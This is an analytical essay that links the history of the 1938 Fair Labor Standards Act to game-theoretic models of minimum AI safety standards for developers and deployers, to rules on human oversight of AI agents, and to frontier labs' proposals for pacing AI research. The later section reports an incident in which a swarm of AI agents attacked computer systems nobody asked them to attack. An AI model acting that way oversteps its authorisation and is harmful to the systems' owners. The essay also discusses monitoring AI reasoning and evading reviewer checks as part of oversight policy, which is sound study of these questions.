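In 1933, during the Depression, Congress suspended the antitrust laws so that each industry could write a code of fair competition with minimum wages and maximum hours. Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* describes the general agreement that President Franklin Roosevelt offered employers in the meantime, which required a minimum wage of $12 to $15 a week and a workweek of 35 to 40 hours. Employers signed more than 2.3 million of these agreements, covering 16.3 million workers, and could then display a blue eagle. Patriotic customers were supposed to buy only from businesses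 that had one. The first full code, for cotton textiles, set a 40-hour week, ended child labor in the mills and fixed minimum weekly pay at $13 in the North and $12 in the South.

In return, the codes also let companies agree to compete less. Fishback and Seltzer (2020) report in *The Rise of American Minimum Wages, 1912-1968* that violations largely went unpunished. In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the system because it gave private interests the power to make law.

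The months that followed came closest in this history to an experiment in removing a minimum standard. In 1935, according to Grossman, about 40 percent of government contractors, with 1.5 million workers, paid less than the codes had required and worked their employees longer. During the 1936 election campaign, a girl tried to hand Roosevelt a note about the sewing factory where she worked. The factory had paid 200 girls at least $11 a week until a few months earlier, and now paid them $4, $5 or $6.

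These contractors were under unusual pressure because the government had to give each contract to the lowest bidder. Some may also have been ignoring the codes before the Court's decision. Most of them, moreover, were not among the 40 percent that had fallen below the old standard, at least in the first year. The figures fit a race to the bottom that was fastest where price alone decided who got the work. In 1936 Congress passed a separate law requiring most government suppliers to pay a prevailing minimum wage and keep to a 40-hour week.

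### From 40 cents to 25

In March 1937 the Supreme Court upheld a state minimum wage, and in May Roosevelt sent Congress a bill for a national one. The bill proposed a minimum of 40 cents an hour and a 40-hour week, with a board that could order stricter standards. In his *Message to Congress on Establishing Minimum Wages and Maximum Hours* (1937), he explained that well-meaning employers hadn't raised standards themselves because they had "no machinery for agreeing among themselves" and no way to bind the "minority of chiselers" in their ranks. A promise didn't help in the game between two firms either, because each firm still gained by breaking it.

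The Senate passed the bill that summer, but in December the House sent it back to committee by 218 votes to 198. Two supporters of Roosevelt's program then won Democratic primaries in Alabama and Florida, and southern congressmen noticed. In May 1938 the House passed a revised bill by 314 to 97. In all, members of Congress proposed 72 amendments, almost all of which would have weakened the bill, and one supporter suggested that the Secretary of Labor report within 90 days "whether anyone is subject to the bill".

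The final Act set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, which rose to 30 cents after a year and was to reach 40 cents by 1945. Committees for each industry could recommend reaching 40 cents sooner. Employers could still ask for more than 44 hours a week, but they had to pay time and a half for the extra hours. The threshold fell to 40 hours by October 1940.

Grossman says the covered industries employed about a fifth of the labor force, while Fishback and Seltzer put coverage at about half of private-sector workers. Much of the difference probably comes from the totals they use, because the labor force also included the unemployed, public employees and the self-employed. The first minimum wage did not raise pay for most covered workers. An article from the time, reproduced by VCU Libraries (1939), gives an estimate that 300,000 people got a raise and about four times as many got shorter hours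 or overtime pay.

The Supreme Court considered the Act in *United States v. Darby* (1941), after the government charged a Georgia lumber manufacturer with paying less than 25 cents an hour. The government argued that no state acting alone could require much higher labor standards than the states it competed with. The manufacturer's lawyer answered that Congress was taking away the natural advantages of some regions to benefit others. The Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, accepting that Congress could stop companies from using interstate trade to compete through substandard labor conditions.

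### Employers who wanted the rule

Robert Jackson, then an assistant attorney general, defended the bill before Congress in June 1937. In his published testimony, *Children of the Rich and Children of the Poor* (1937), he argued that it would protect "the great majority of employers who really desire to treat labor fairly" from rivals who undercut them with sweatshop methods. Isador Lubin, the commissioner of labor statistics, told the same hearing that in a depression a company succeeded by overworking its employees rather than by efficiency, and that employers with high standards had to follow to survive. The bill would set a "plane of competition" well above the one companies could maintain without a law, and companies would still compete through better machines or management.

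Fishback and Seltzer found that some employers supported the bill because they wanted relief from southern competition. These included high-wage makers of shoes and textiles in New England and high-wage lumber producers in the Northwest. Representative Samuel McReynolds of Tennessee called the bill "a tariff against southern goods" in a speech quoted in *Assault on the Low-Wage Economy* (Wu, 2025), a study of the Act's effects on the South.

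The distribution of low wages supports McReynolds. Wu cites a 1939 survey of manufacturing workers who earned less than 30 cents an hour, the minimum that was about to take effect:

| Region | Share of manufacturing workers earning under 30 cents |
|---|---|
| Midwest | 1.6% |
| Northeast | 2.9% |
| Southeast | 23.1% |
| Georgia | 27.9% |

A typical northern mill therefore had to change very little, while many of its southern competitors had to raise wages or lay off workers. In the two-firm game, this is like a rule whose costs fall mainly on the rival. Even so, Jackson may have been right about the same mills. A company paying 40 cents might have had to cut wages the following year to match a competitor paying 20, and a minimum would have removed that pressure. To separate the two motives, we would need to know whether northern employers were already cutting wages because of southern prices,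 or were under no such pressure and saw a chance to raise their rivals' costs.

Wade Kitchens, a congressman from Arkansas, made a more economic case in his *Speech on the Fair Labor Standards Act* (1938). Banks in New York State held about $750 in demand deposits for each resident, while banks in Arkansas held about $50. Kitchens concluded that Arkansas employers had far less money for payrolls, so a wage that suited New York would leave his constituents without jobs. Bank deposits are a crude measure of what employers can pay, but low wages were one of the few things a poor state could offer to attract manufacturers.

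Like a tariff, a national minimum wage raises the price of southern goods in northern shops. But the extra money goes to the southern workers who keep their jobs, not to the government. That may be why the southern public was less hostile to the law than southern congressmen were. In a national poll in February 1938, 67 percent of people favored the law, and supporters clearly outnumbered opponents in the South. Seltzer's analysis of the votes in Congress also found no separate North-South divide after accounting for other differences between constituencies. The share of workers earning less than the minimum and the legislator's ideology mattered most to how legislators voted.

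### Jobs, machines and hours in the South

Wu compares manufacturing in 1937 and 1939, the years before and after the Act took effect, using newly digitized census records for each industry in each state. If the Act eliminated jobs, employment should have done worse where more workers earned less than the minimum. Wu finds this pattern and calls the reductions "substantial". The coefficient for employment is −0.037, with a standard error of 0.012, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The coefficient for total wages is almost the same, at −0.038. If both estimates are right, workers in the most exposed industries earned less as a group, even though some got a raise.

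The coefficient doesn't translate directly into a number of lost jobs, and Wu doesn't give one. There are also reasons to treat the coefficient with caution. The recession that began in 1937 may have hit low-wage industries harder for reasons unrelated to the law. The survey that measures exposure dates from 1939, after the first minimum had already changed some wages, and relied on employers who chose to answer. The published equation controls for industry and year but not for lasting differences between states, so the estimated effect may include gaps that existed before the Act. Wu's finding still deserves weight because it fits the simple prediction that raising the wage floor affects employment most where the floor is furthest above what employers were paying.

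Industries reacted very differently to the Act. *The Effects of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* (Seltzer, 1997) covers southern seamless stocking mills and southern lumber firms. The stocking mills replaced workers with machines. Seltzer also found in an earlier dissertation that automatic machines replaced hand-operated ones particularly in the plants with the lowest wages. Employment at southern lumber firms fell relative to northern and western ones, but wartime orders and changes in their timber supply prevented an absolute decline. Many of them also avoided the minimum, either by breaking the law or by selling only within their own state, where the Act didn't apply. Tobacco companies hardly had to adjust, because low-wage labor made up little of their costs and smokers kept buying at higher prices.

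Machines can prevent some job losses, because a more productive mill can stay open. In Wu's simulation of the southern economy, the share of southeastern workers in covered manufacturing falls to 88 percent of its earlier level if firms can change their technology, and to about 80 percent if they can't. The model relies on many assumptions, so these figures illustrate how the adjustment might work and don't measure what happened.

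*Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (Costa, 2000) compares working hours in wholesale trade, which the Act covered, and retail trade, which it mostly didn't. It uses monthly surveys from 1935 to 1941 and the censuses of 1940 and 1950. When the standard week became 5 percent shorter, the proportion of people working more than 40 hours fell by at least 18 percent. In the South, it fell by 23 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

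The regional gap shows how two minimum standards can support each other. Suppose an employee works 48 hours a week at 50 cents an hour and earns $24. With overtime after 44 hours, the employer owes pay for the equivalent of 50 hours. The employer can cut the hourly rate to 48 cents and still pay $24 for the same hours. An employer already paying the minimum wage can't do this, so the overtime rule has its full effect. Costa (1998), an earlier version of the study, found that employers offset part of the overtime cost by adjusting basic wages, and that southern employers were less able to do so. Shorter hours did not lead to the overall increase in hiring that many of the Act's supporters had hoped for.

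### The workers Congress left out

The bill excluded farm workers from the beginning, and Congress widened the exclusion before passing it. The final Act also exempted many people who packed, stored or canned crops or made butter and cheese. Farmers sold much of what they grew in other states, so a lack of interstate trade can't explain these exemptions. Representative Harold Knutson of Minnesota complained that even with farms exempt, farmers would struggle to hire anyone who could find a factory job with better pay and half the hours.

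Retail shops, domestic service and most local services were outside the Act too. In the South, many of the workers in the excluded jobs were Black, and *Farm Workers and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (Linder, 1987) describes the exclusion of farm labor as racial discrimination. Wu's model includes a further harm from incomplete coverage, because people who lost factory jobs could move into farming, where no minimum protected them and their work may have been less productive. This is a form of the relocation that Revesz predicted, except that workers moved rather than employers.

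Congress extended the Act to many farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other services in 1966. *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (Derenoncourt and Montialoux, 2020) compared the newly covered industries with others, using more than 1,000 tables of hourly wages. Wages in the newly covered industries rose sharply, by nearly twice as much for Black workers as for white workers, and the extension played a critical part in narrowing the earnings gap between them. Exempting these industries had helped Congress agree on a law in 1938, and without the exemption it might have passed nothing. But the exemption also left some of the lowest-paid workers uncovered for 28 years and gave their employers a strong reason to defend it.

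### 109 inspectors

In its first year, the Wage and Hour Division had 109 inspectors for about 250,000 establishments, or one for every 2,300. An inspector who visited one establishment every working day would have needed about nine years to visit all 2,300. The Division received 32,802 complaints that year, about 300 for each inspector.

A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $10,000, and a repeated one up to six months in prison, but Wu reports that courts rarely imposed either. Employers who had underpaid workers usually just paid the missing wages, which is a weak deterrent. If an employer saves $1,000 by underpaying and has a 25 percent chance of being made to repay it, the expected penalty is $250. Underpaying remains profitable at any chance of detection below 100 percent, unless a fine or a damaged reputation adds to the cost.

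The lumber firms took advantage of this, but many other employers complied. After the first year, William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor (AFL), remarked on how many had done so voluntarily. He had no obvious reason to flatter employers, though he may have wanted to defend a law his members had come to value. The low starting rate probably helped more than anything, since most employers already paid it. Employers also had to keep records of wages and hours, and workers could tell when their pay was wrong.

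### Whether the minimum became the maximum

Some union leaders opposed the bill. Samuel (2000), in *Troubled passage*, traces their doubts to Samuel Gompers, the AFL's founding president, who wanted unions rather than governments to set men's wages. Many AFL officials privately repeated the movement's old saying that "the minimum tends to become the maximum". They expected employers to treat the legal minimum as the proper wage, and workers to see less reason to join a union. In early 1938 the AFL and the National Association of Manufacturers both opposed a version of the bill that would have set up a wage board.

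The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a rival group of unions, supported a board. Among its leaders, Sidney Hillman, whose clothing workers were badly paid and easy to undercut, worked hard for the bill, but John L. Lewis of the mineworkers had already won better terms for his members and took little interest.

Wages soon rose above the minimum. By 1943 the Labor Department expected every covered industry to reach 40 cents that year, two years ahead of schedule, and Fishback and Seltzer (2021) describe the original rates as effectively obsolete during World War II. The AFL was defending the minimum by 1944, and two years later it began campaigning for $1 an hour. The fear had proved wrong, but this was likely because the war created a shortage of workers and unions were strong enough to bargain for more. A continued Depression would have been a harder test.

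Section 18 of the Act is a savings clause that lets states and cities require more than the federal minimum, although Congress could have prohibited this. Complying with the Act doesn't excuse an employer from a state law or city ordinance that sets a higher minimum wage or a shorter maximum workweek, so an employer covered by both has to meet the stricter standard. The clause has become more important as the federal rate has fallen behind.

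The Act has no automatic adjustment for inflation, so Congress must vote on every increase. The federal minimum's purchasing power peaked in 1968, and the rate has been $7.25 since 2009. By 2019 it bought less than the 1950 minimum had. States have filled much of the gap. In 1939, 18 of them had at least one minimum wage above the federal rate, and as many as 32 did at some point after 2000. According to a federal estimate, 60 percent of US workers lived in states with a higher minimum in 2019 (cited in Fishback and Seltzer, excerpted by Job Market Monitor, 2022).

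For most of the other 40 percent, no minimum wage law guaranteed more than $7.25. The federal rate didn't stop their states from going higher, and some of those states would probably have no minimum wage without it. But a minimum that Congress has to keep raising can lose its value if Congress does nothing, without anyone having to vote against workers.

### From wages to the supervision of agents

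The campaign for the Act suggests how to judge AI companies that ask for binding rules on human oversight. If a company would have to hire more reviewers under the rule it proposes, its support is good evidence that competition has been holding it back. If it already meets the rule and its smaller rivals don't, it may, like the New England mills, want to raise its rivals' costs. Its proposal could still be good, since the mixed motives of the Act's supporters did not make 25 cents an hour an unreasonable minimum wage, but regulators should get their cost estimates from someone else.

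A legislature could also copy the Act's gradual start. The first minimum was one that most employers already met, and the Act set out years in advance how far it would rise. An oversight law could first require human approval for a few dangerous actions and publish a timetable for the rest. Following the 1936 law on government suppliers, a legislature could start even smaller by requiring oversight only from companies that sell agents to the government. A savings clause like section 18 would let states go further in the meantime.

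Measurement is much harder to copy. To check a wage, an inspector divides a week's pay by the hours worked. Even this caused disputes, because the Act didn't define "work". According to the encyclopedia entry *Fair Labor Standards Act*, Congress had to pass another law after courts sided with employees in the 1940s. Employers could also falsify the result. Grossman describes how Joseph Tipaldo, a Brooklyn laundry manager, had to raise nine women's pay from $10 a week to the state minimum of $14.88 and then forced them to hand back the difference.

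Those women knew exactly what Tipaldo had taken from them, but a customer whose insurance claim an agent has rejected can't tell whether a person reviewed it carefully, glanced at it or never saw it. The reviewer knows, so a law could give reviewers a protected way to report that they have too many cases or may not overrule the agent. This would probably bring in fewer complaints than the Wage and Hour Division received, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading still gets paid in full. Inspectors would have to do more checking themselves, for instance with planted requests.

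A stocking mill that replaced half its workers with machines and paid the rest 25 cents complied fully with the Act. But an insurer that responds to an oversight rule by replacing its reviewers with a second AI model has removed the human review that the rule was meant to secure. A minimum wage law can let employers choose between workers and machines, but an oversight law has to specify when an automatic reviewer is enough and when a person is required. Costa's results on overtime suggest that an oversight law should also set more than one requirement, since a company that has to pay for every approval can still rush its reviewers, much as employers cut basic wages to pay for overtime.

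States now exceed the federal minimum wage more freely than the government's lawyers in 1918 would have predicted, perhaps partly because of the kind of work involved. The Act first covered factories, whose goods competed with those of other states, and Congress later extended it to restaurants, hotels and other services that have to stay near their customers. AI agents could resemble factories if an oversight rule applies where the reviewers work, or local services if it applies where the customers live.

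## A model of minimum safety standards for AI developers and deployers

The safety of an AI product often depends on two companies, the developer of the general model and the deployer, and a law may bind only one of them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to work out how the other company responds. They find that a weak minimum standard for the deployer alone can make the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Well-chosen minimums for both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits.

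In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer describes a company that uses another company's general model to build software that summarizes doctors' notes. The model's developer decides how to train and test the model and which safeguards to include. The software company decides how to validate the product in clinics, how much human review to pay for and how to monitor errors. The developer can't foresee every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find weaknesses in the model it has bought.

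### The order of play

The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the final product, or for both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to safety level *x*.
4. The deployer brings the product to its final level *y*, which can't be lower than *x*, and sells it.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The developer moves first but can predict how the deployer will respond.

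In the simplest version, safety is the only thing buyers pay for. The product earns *r* for each unit of safety, and the developer gets a share *d* of that revenue. The payoffs are:

- Developer: *d* × *r* × *y* − *a* × *x*²
- Deployer: (1 − *d*) × *r* × *y* − *b* × (*y* − *x*)²

The coefficients *a* and *b* determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squares, doubling a contribution quadruples its cost.

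### A minimum for the deployer alone

Suppose *r* is 2, the companies share revenue equally, and *a* and *b* are both 1. The developer then earns *y* − *x*² and the deployer earns *y* − (*y* − *x*)². (Laufer and colleagues use a revenue of 1 in their own example. Doubling it doubles every safety level and quadruples every payoff.)

The deployer acts last, and each extra unit of safety brings it 1 in revenue. The cost per unit of adding a little more is twice what it has already added, so it adds 0.5 however much the developer supplied. The developer faces the same trade-off and also supplies 0.5. The product's total safety is then 1, and each company earns 1 in revenue minus 0.25 in costs, or 0.75.

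Now the regulator requires the deployer to sell nothing with a safety level below 0.9. The developer can now supply no safety and rely on the deployer to add the full 0.9. The developer then earns 0.9 at no cost, which is better than 0.75. The deployer earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market. The product's safety therefore falls from 1 to 0.9, which still complies with the law.

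Under any minimum *m* between 0.5 and 1, a developer that supplies nothing earns *m*, so supplying nothing is more profitable when *m* is above 0.75. Below 0.75, both companies behave as they did without a minimum. Every minimum between 0.75 and 1 makes the product less safe than having no minimum, and the largest drop, almost a quarter, occurs just above 0.75. At exactly 1, the product is as safe as it was without a minimum, but the deployer earns nothing. Above 1, the developer has to contribute something, or the deployer would lose money and leave.

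The range of minimums that backfire also depends on how the companies share revenue. If the developer gets 20 percent, only minimums between 0.9 and 1 backfire. If it gets 80 percent, the range starts at about 0.61. A developer with a large share contributes more without a rule, so it can save more by stopping.

### Why each company wants the rule to bind the other

Suppose the regulator instead sets a minimum of 1 for the developer's model and 2 for the final product. Each company contributes 1, safety doubles to 2, and each earns 2 − 1 = 1. The table compares this with the other possibilities.

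| Rule | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Final product at least 2 | 0.59 | 2 | 1.66 | 0 |
| Developer's model at least 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Model at least 1, product at least 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row gives the highest total profit that any pair of contributions can produce, but the companies can't reach it just by promising to contribute those amounts. Once the developer has supplied 1, the deployer earns 1.25 by stopping at 1.5 and only 1 by continuing to 2. Stopping at 1.5 would leave the developer with 0.5, so the developer supplies less to begin with. As in the game between two rival firms, both do worse than they could because neither can trust the other to do its part.

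A rule solves this by removing the deployer's option to stop early, so the developer can safely supply more. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a commitment device and point out that the companies would be willing to pay for it, up to a combined 0.5 in the example.

But each company does best when a minimum standard binds only the other, and for the developer, that standard must be high. Both might therefore tell a legislature that they favor regulation and then fight over which of them it should cover. A developer that asks for strict duties on deployers may just want them to pay for safety.

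The table also shows that a minimum of 2 for the deployer alone makes the product as safe as both minimums together. In this example, the developer's minimum only changes who pays, but that still matters because a deployer that just breaks even would leave the market if the rule also brought paperwork.

One objection is that the companies could write the levels 1 and 2 into a contract. If a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce a minimum, a court could presumably enforce the contract too. Laufer and colleagues partly accept this, since they take their result to suggest that simple revenue sharing is a poor contract for such products. A hospital chain might negotiate a better one, but a start-up that buys access to a model on standard terms probably can't.

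### When minimums backfire

Laufer and colleagues prove that the example generalizes. In the version with safety alone, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some minimum for the deployer backfires. This happens only if the minimum is lower than the safety level the product would have reached anyway and the deployer does exactly what the rule requires. A rule that covers only the developer never backfires.

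Minimum standards for both companies can still fail if the developer's minimum is too low. If the final product must have a safety level of 0.9 and the model only 0.1, the developer supplies 0.1, earns 0.89 and leaves the rest to the deployer. A developer's minimum of 0.4 is enough to prevent this. The developer would earn only 0.74 by supplying 0.4, so it goes back to supplying 0.5, and the product's safety returns to 1.

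A second version of the model adds performance, meaning how well the product does its job. Buyers pay for both safety and performance, and each company decides how much to spend on each. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) published this version under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July. In this version, at least one minimum safety standard backfires whenever both companies would have spent something on both safety and performance without a rule.

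Whether the companies would invest in safety without a rule depends on how work on safety or performance affects the cost of the other. They would if safety work makes performance cheaper, leaves its cost unchanged, or makes it more expensive only up to a limit. If the other cost and revenue coefficients are all 1, the coefficient for this interaction has to be below 1. When the conflict is so strong that the companies would spend only on performance, safety starts at zero and no rule can reduce it.

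A similar theorem covers rules that benefit everyone. These rules set the developer's minimum slightly above what the developer would have supplied, and raise the product's minimum by twice as much. In the example with safety alone, minimums of 0.6 and 1.2 give each company 0.84 instead of 0.75. Laufer and colleagues can't guarantee this gain if safety and performance strongly support each other, because the market may already reward companies for investing in both.

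They also solved the two-attribute game numerically. The first set of calculations covers 105,651 pairs of minimums for companies that share revenue equally, with no interaction between the costs of safety and performance. Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. As the deployer's minimum rises towards that level, the developer's contribution suddenly drops.

The second set, of 49,686 games, tests whether bargaining prevents this. The companies learn the minimums and then choose one of 98 ways to divide the revenue. Laufer and colleagues tried three kinds of agreement, which maximized the sum of the two profits, their product, or the smaller of the two. Some rules backfired under all three. But they describe the backfiring rules as a narrow group with modest effects on safety, and found that a wider range of rules benefited both companies. These results favor regulation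 more than the paper's title suggests, although the share of the grid where rules backfire doesn't measure how likely a real law is to backfire.

### Buyers, measurements and penalties

The model's value depends on how well its assumptions fit the AI market, because it doesn't measure the effects of any existing law. It assumes, for example, that buyers pay more for a safer product. If they pay only a tenth as much for each unit of safety, every safety level in the example shrinks to a tenth, so the product reaches 0.1 without a rule and minimums between 0.075 and 0.1 backfire. In the two-attribute version, if buyers pay nothing for safety, safety stays at zero unless safety work also makes performance cheaper. A minimum can't reduce safety that is already at zero, so backfiring is a danger mainly where the market already produces some safety. If a race to the bottom has removed almost all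 human oversight, a weak rule can't reduce it much further.

The payoffs also omit harm to people who don't buy the product, such as a patient whose records the software summarizes wrongly. A rule that makes both companies worse off could still be justified by the harm it prevents.

Regulators in the model can measure the safety of the final product exactly. An inspector who can't do this may instead count something the deployer does, such as hours of human review. In the example, this removes the incentive that makes the rule backfire. If the deployer must add at least 0.6 however safe the developer's AI model is, the developer gains nothing by supplying less than its usual 0.5, and the product reaches 1.1. The developer can pass its work to the deployer only when the law sets a target for the final result. But a rule about the deployer's effort invites compliance targeting, because a company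 can comply by paying reviewers for hours in which they barely read.

Laufer and colleagues also assume penalties strict enough that nobody breaks the rule. Weaker enforcement doesn't help much. Suppose a deployer that ignores the 0.9 minimum faces an expected penalty of 0.04. If the developer supplied nothing, the deployer would do better to add 0.5 and risk the penalty. The developer can prevent this by supplying 0.2, just enough to make compliance worthwhile. The developer then earns 0.86, and the product's safety still ends at 0.9. If the developer instead supplies nothing because it overestimates the penalty, safety ends at 0.5, half the level with no rule.

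The two companies' contributions to safety are also perfect substitutes in the model, which is doubtful for some kinds of safety. Clinical testing by the software company, however extensive, may not make up for a hidden weakness in the general AI model. A developer that neglected such a weakness could leave its customers unable to meet the minimum standard, and would then lose their business.

### Competing deployers and a later bargain

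In a newer model with several competing deployers, minimum standards don't backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of travel agencies with a chatbot built on one developer's AI model. The chatbot sometimes gives customers bad advice, for instance about the legal terms of a cancellation, which loses the agency money or harms its reputation. The developer first invests in safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency, and each agency decides how much further training to pay for.

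A minimum safety standard for the agencies changes nothing if they would have met it anyway. A higher minimum makes the chatbots safer, and the developer never responds by investing less. If the regulator sets a minimum for the developer instead, the agencies may reduce their own training, but total safety doesn't fall. Very strict rules can lead the agencies to give up the chatbot or the developer to leave the market.

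Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters most. In the earlier model, the developer decides how much to invest after securing its share of the revenue. In Tsoy's model, the agencies agree on a fee after learning how safe the developer's model is, and an agency that has to do more of the work itself will pay less.

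The same change removes backfiring from the worked example. Suppose the deployer keeps all the revenue and, after the developer has invested, the two negotiate a fee that splits equally what remains after the deployer's own safety costs. The developer still supplies 0.5, the deployer adds 1, and a minimum at or below the resulting level of 1.5 changes neither decision. Whether a weak rule backfires therefore depends on whether a developer that does less for safety is also paid less. Real prices may link pay to safety poorly, since a deployer that buys access at a listed price can respond to a less safe model only by using it less or switching to another.

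Tsoy's results give a separate reason to set a minimum safety standard for developers. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its training benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that value in fees. But Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic accidents.

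Neither model fully covers competition between developers, which Laufer and colleagues leave for later research and Tsoy discusses only briefly. In the worked example, such competition could keep the minimum from backfiring. Under the 0.9 minimum, a deployer whose developer supplies nothing earns 0.09. A rival developer that supplied 0.1 would leave the deployer with 0.26 and still earn 0.89 itself, so it would have good reason to offer this. Other developers could then offer more. This works only if deployers can judge what each developer contributes and switch without much expense. Competition between the most advanced developers may also push them to spend less on safety, a race that neither model includes.

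### Support for supervising agents

None of these models describes AI agents or human oversight, so applying them to agents is an inference. Developers contribute to oversight by building agents that pause before risky actions, explain their plans clearly and keep logs a person can follow. Deployers contribute by hiring, training and listening to reviewers. If a law makes only the deployer responsible for supervision, developers may spend less on these features and leave deployers to hire more reviewers.

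Suppose an insurer's reviewers must catch 90 percent of the planted errors in an agent's decisions. They need two minutes per claim with a display that highlights doubtful points, but five with a raw log, so an insurer without the display must pay for two and a half times as many hours of review to pass the same test. If every insurer must pass it whichever agent it uses, the developer may be able to drop the display without losing many customers. Such a test sets a target for the result, and that kind of rule can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model.

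Liability can create a similar gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in prevention. In its example, a supervisor who approves an agent's last step can be held responsible for an error, but the designer of the memory component that caused the error can't.

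There are also reasons to doubt that developers would cut back. Several sell coding agents directly to users, and a company that is both developer and deployer can't pass the work to anyone else. Vendors have advertised their agents' safeguards, which suggests that some buyers care about them. Researchers could test this by comparing the review tools that developers offer before and after a law binding only deployers takes effect, with customers in places without the law as a control group.

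If the inference is right, it complicates the advice to start gradually, as the Fair Labor Standards Act did, because a first minimum that most companies already meet can backfire when it binds only deployers. A legislature could still start gradually if it set a minimum for developers from the beginning. For example, it could require every agent sold for handling payments to be able to pause before each payment and show the reviewer the reason for it.

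LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) recommends identifying as precisely as possible the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer argues against looking for a single best actor, because a rule for one company changes what the others do. Assigning each duty separately can combine the two approaches. For example, an insurer is best placed to give its reviewers enough time and the authority to overrule an agent, but perhaps only the developer can make the agent stop reliably when overruled.

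## Rival AI laboratories: proposals, models and experiments on slowing down

The developers of the most advanced AI models also race each other. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

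Their statement and the economic models that followed are about how fast companies develop AI, not how closely people supervise it. They apply to supervision only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because the incentives are similar.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian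 ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wrote that some coordination among companies is legally difficult and so would need government support. He was presumably referring to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Congress exempted the industry codes of 1933 from antitrust law.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, it would include a speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. The limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

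Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before passing each one.

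These steps differ in how much they depend on others:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | Anthropic |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all frontier companies | Lawmakers |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support |
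| Agreed limits on capability relative to people | All leading AI companies |
| International coordination | The US, China and other governments |

Anthropic's own steps seem to gain much less time than those it can't take alone. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues in the meantime. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

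*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so its estimate is not independent. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting achieves little because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two.

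Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, the delay probably reduced Anthropic's lead by less than this suggests. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days almost worthless and thinks companies have to stop, while Lifland favors pausing AI research and then negotiating an international agreement. The voluntary steps may be small because competition keeps companies from slowing down more, or because companies don't want to slow down much.

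### Choosing a yardstick

If AI companies agree on limits, they need a measure that works for all of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, along with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Under this proposal, developers would not go below a given value until they reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

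Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The measure therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This last objection is an example of relocation, because the race would move from a stage of training that the limit covers to one that it doesn't.

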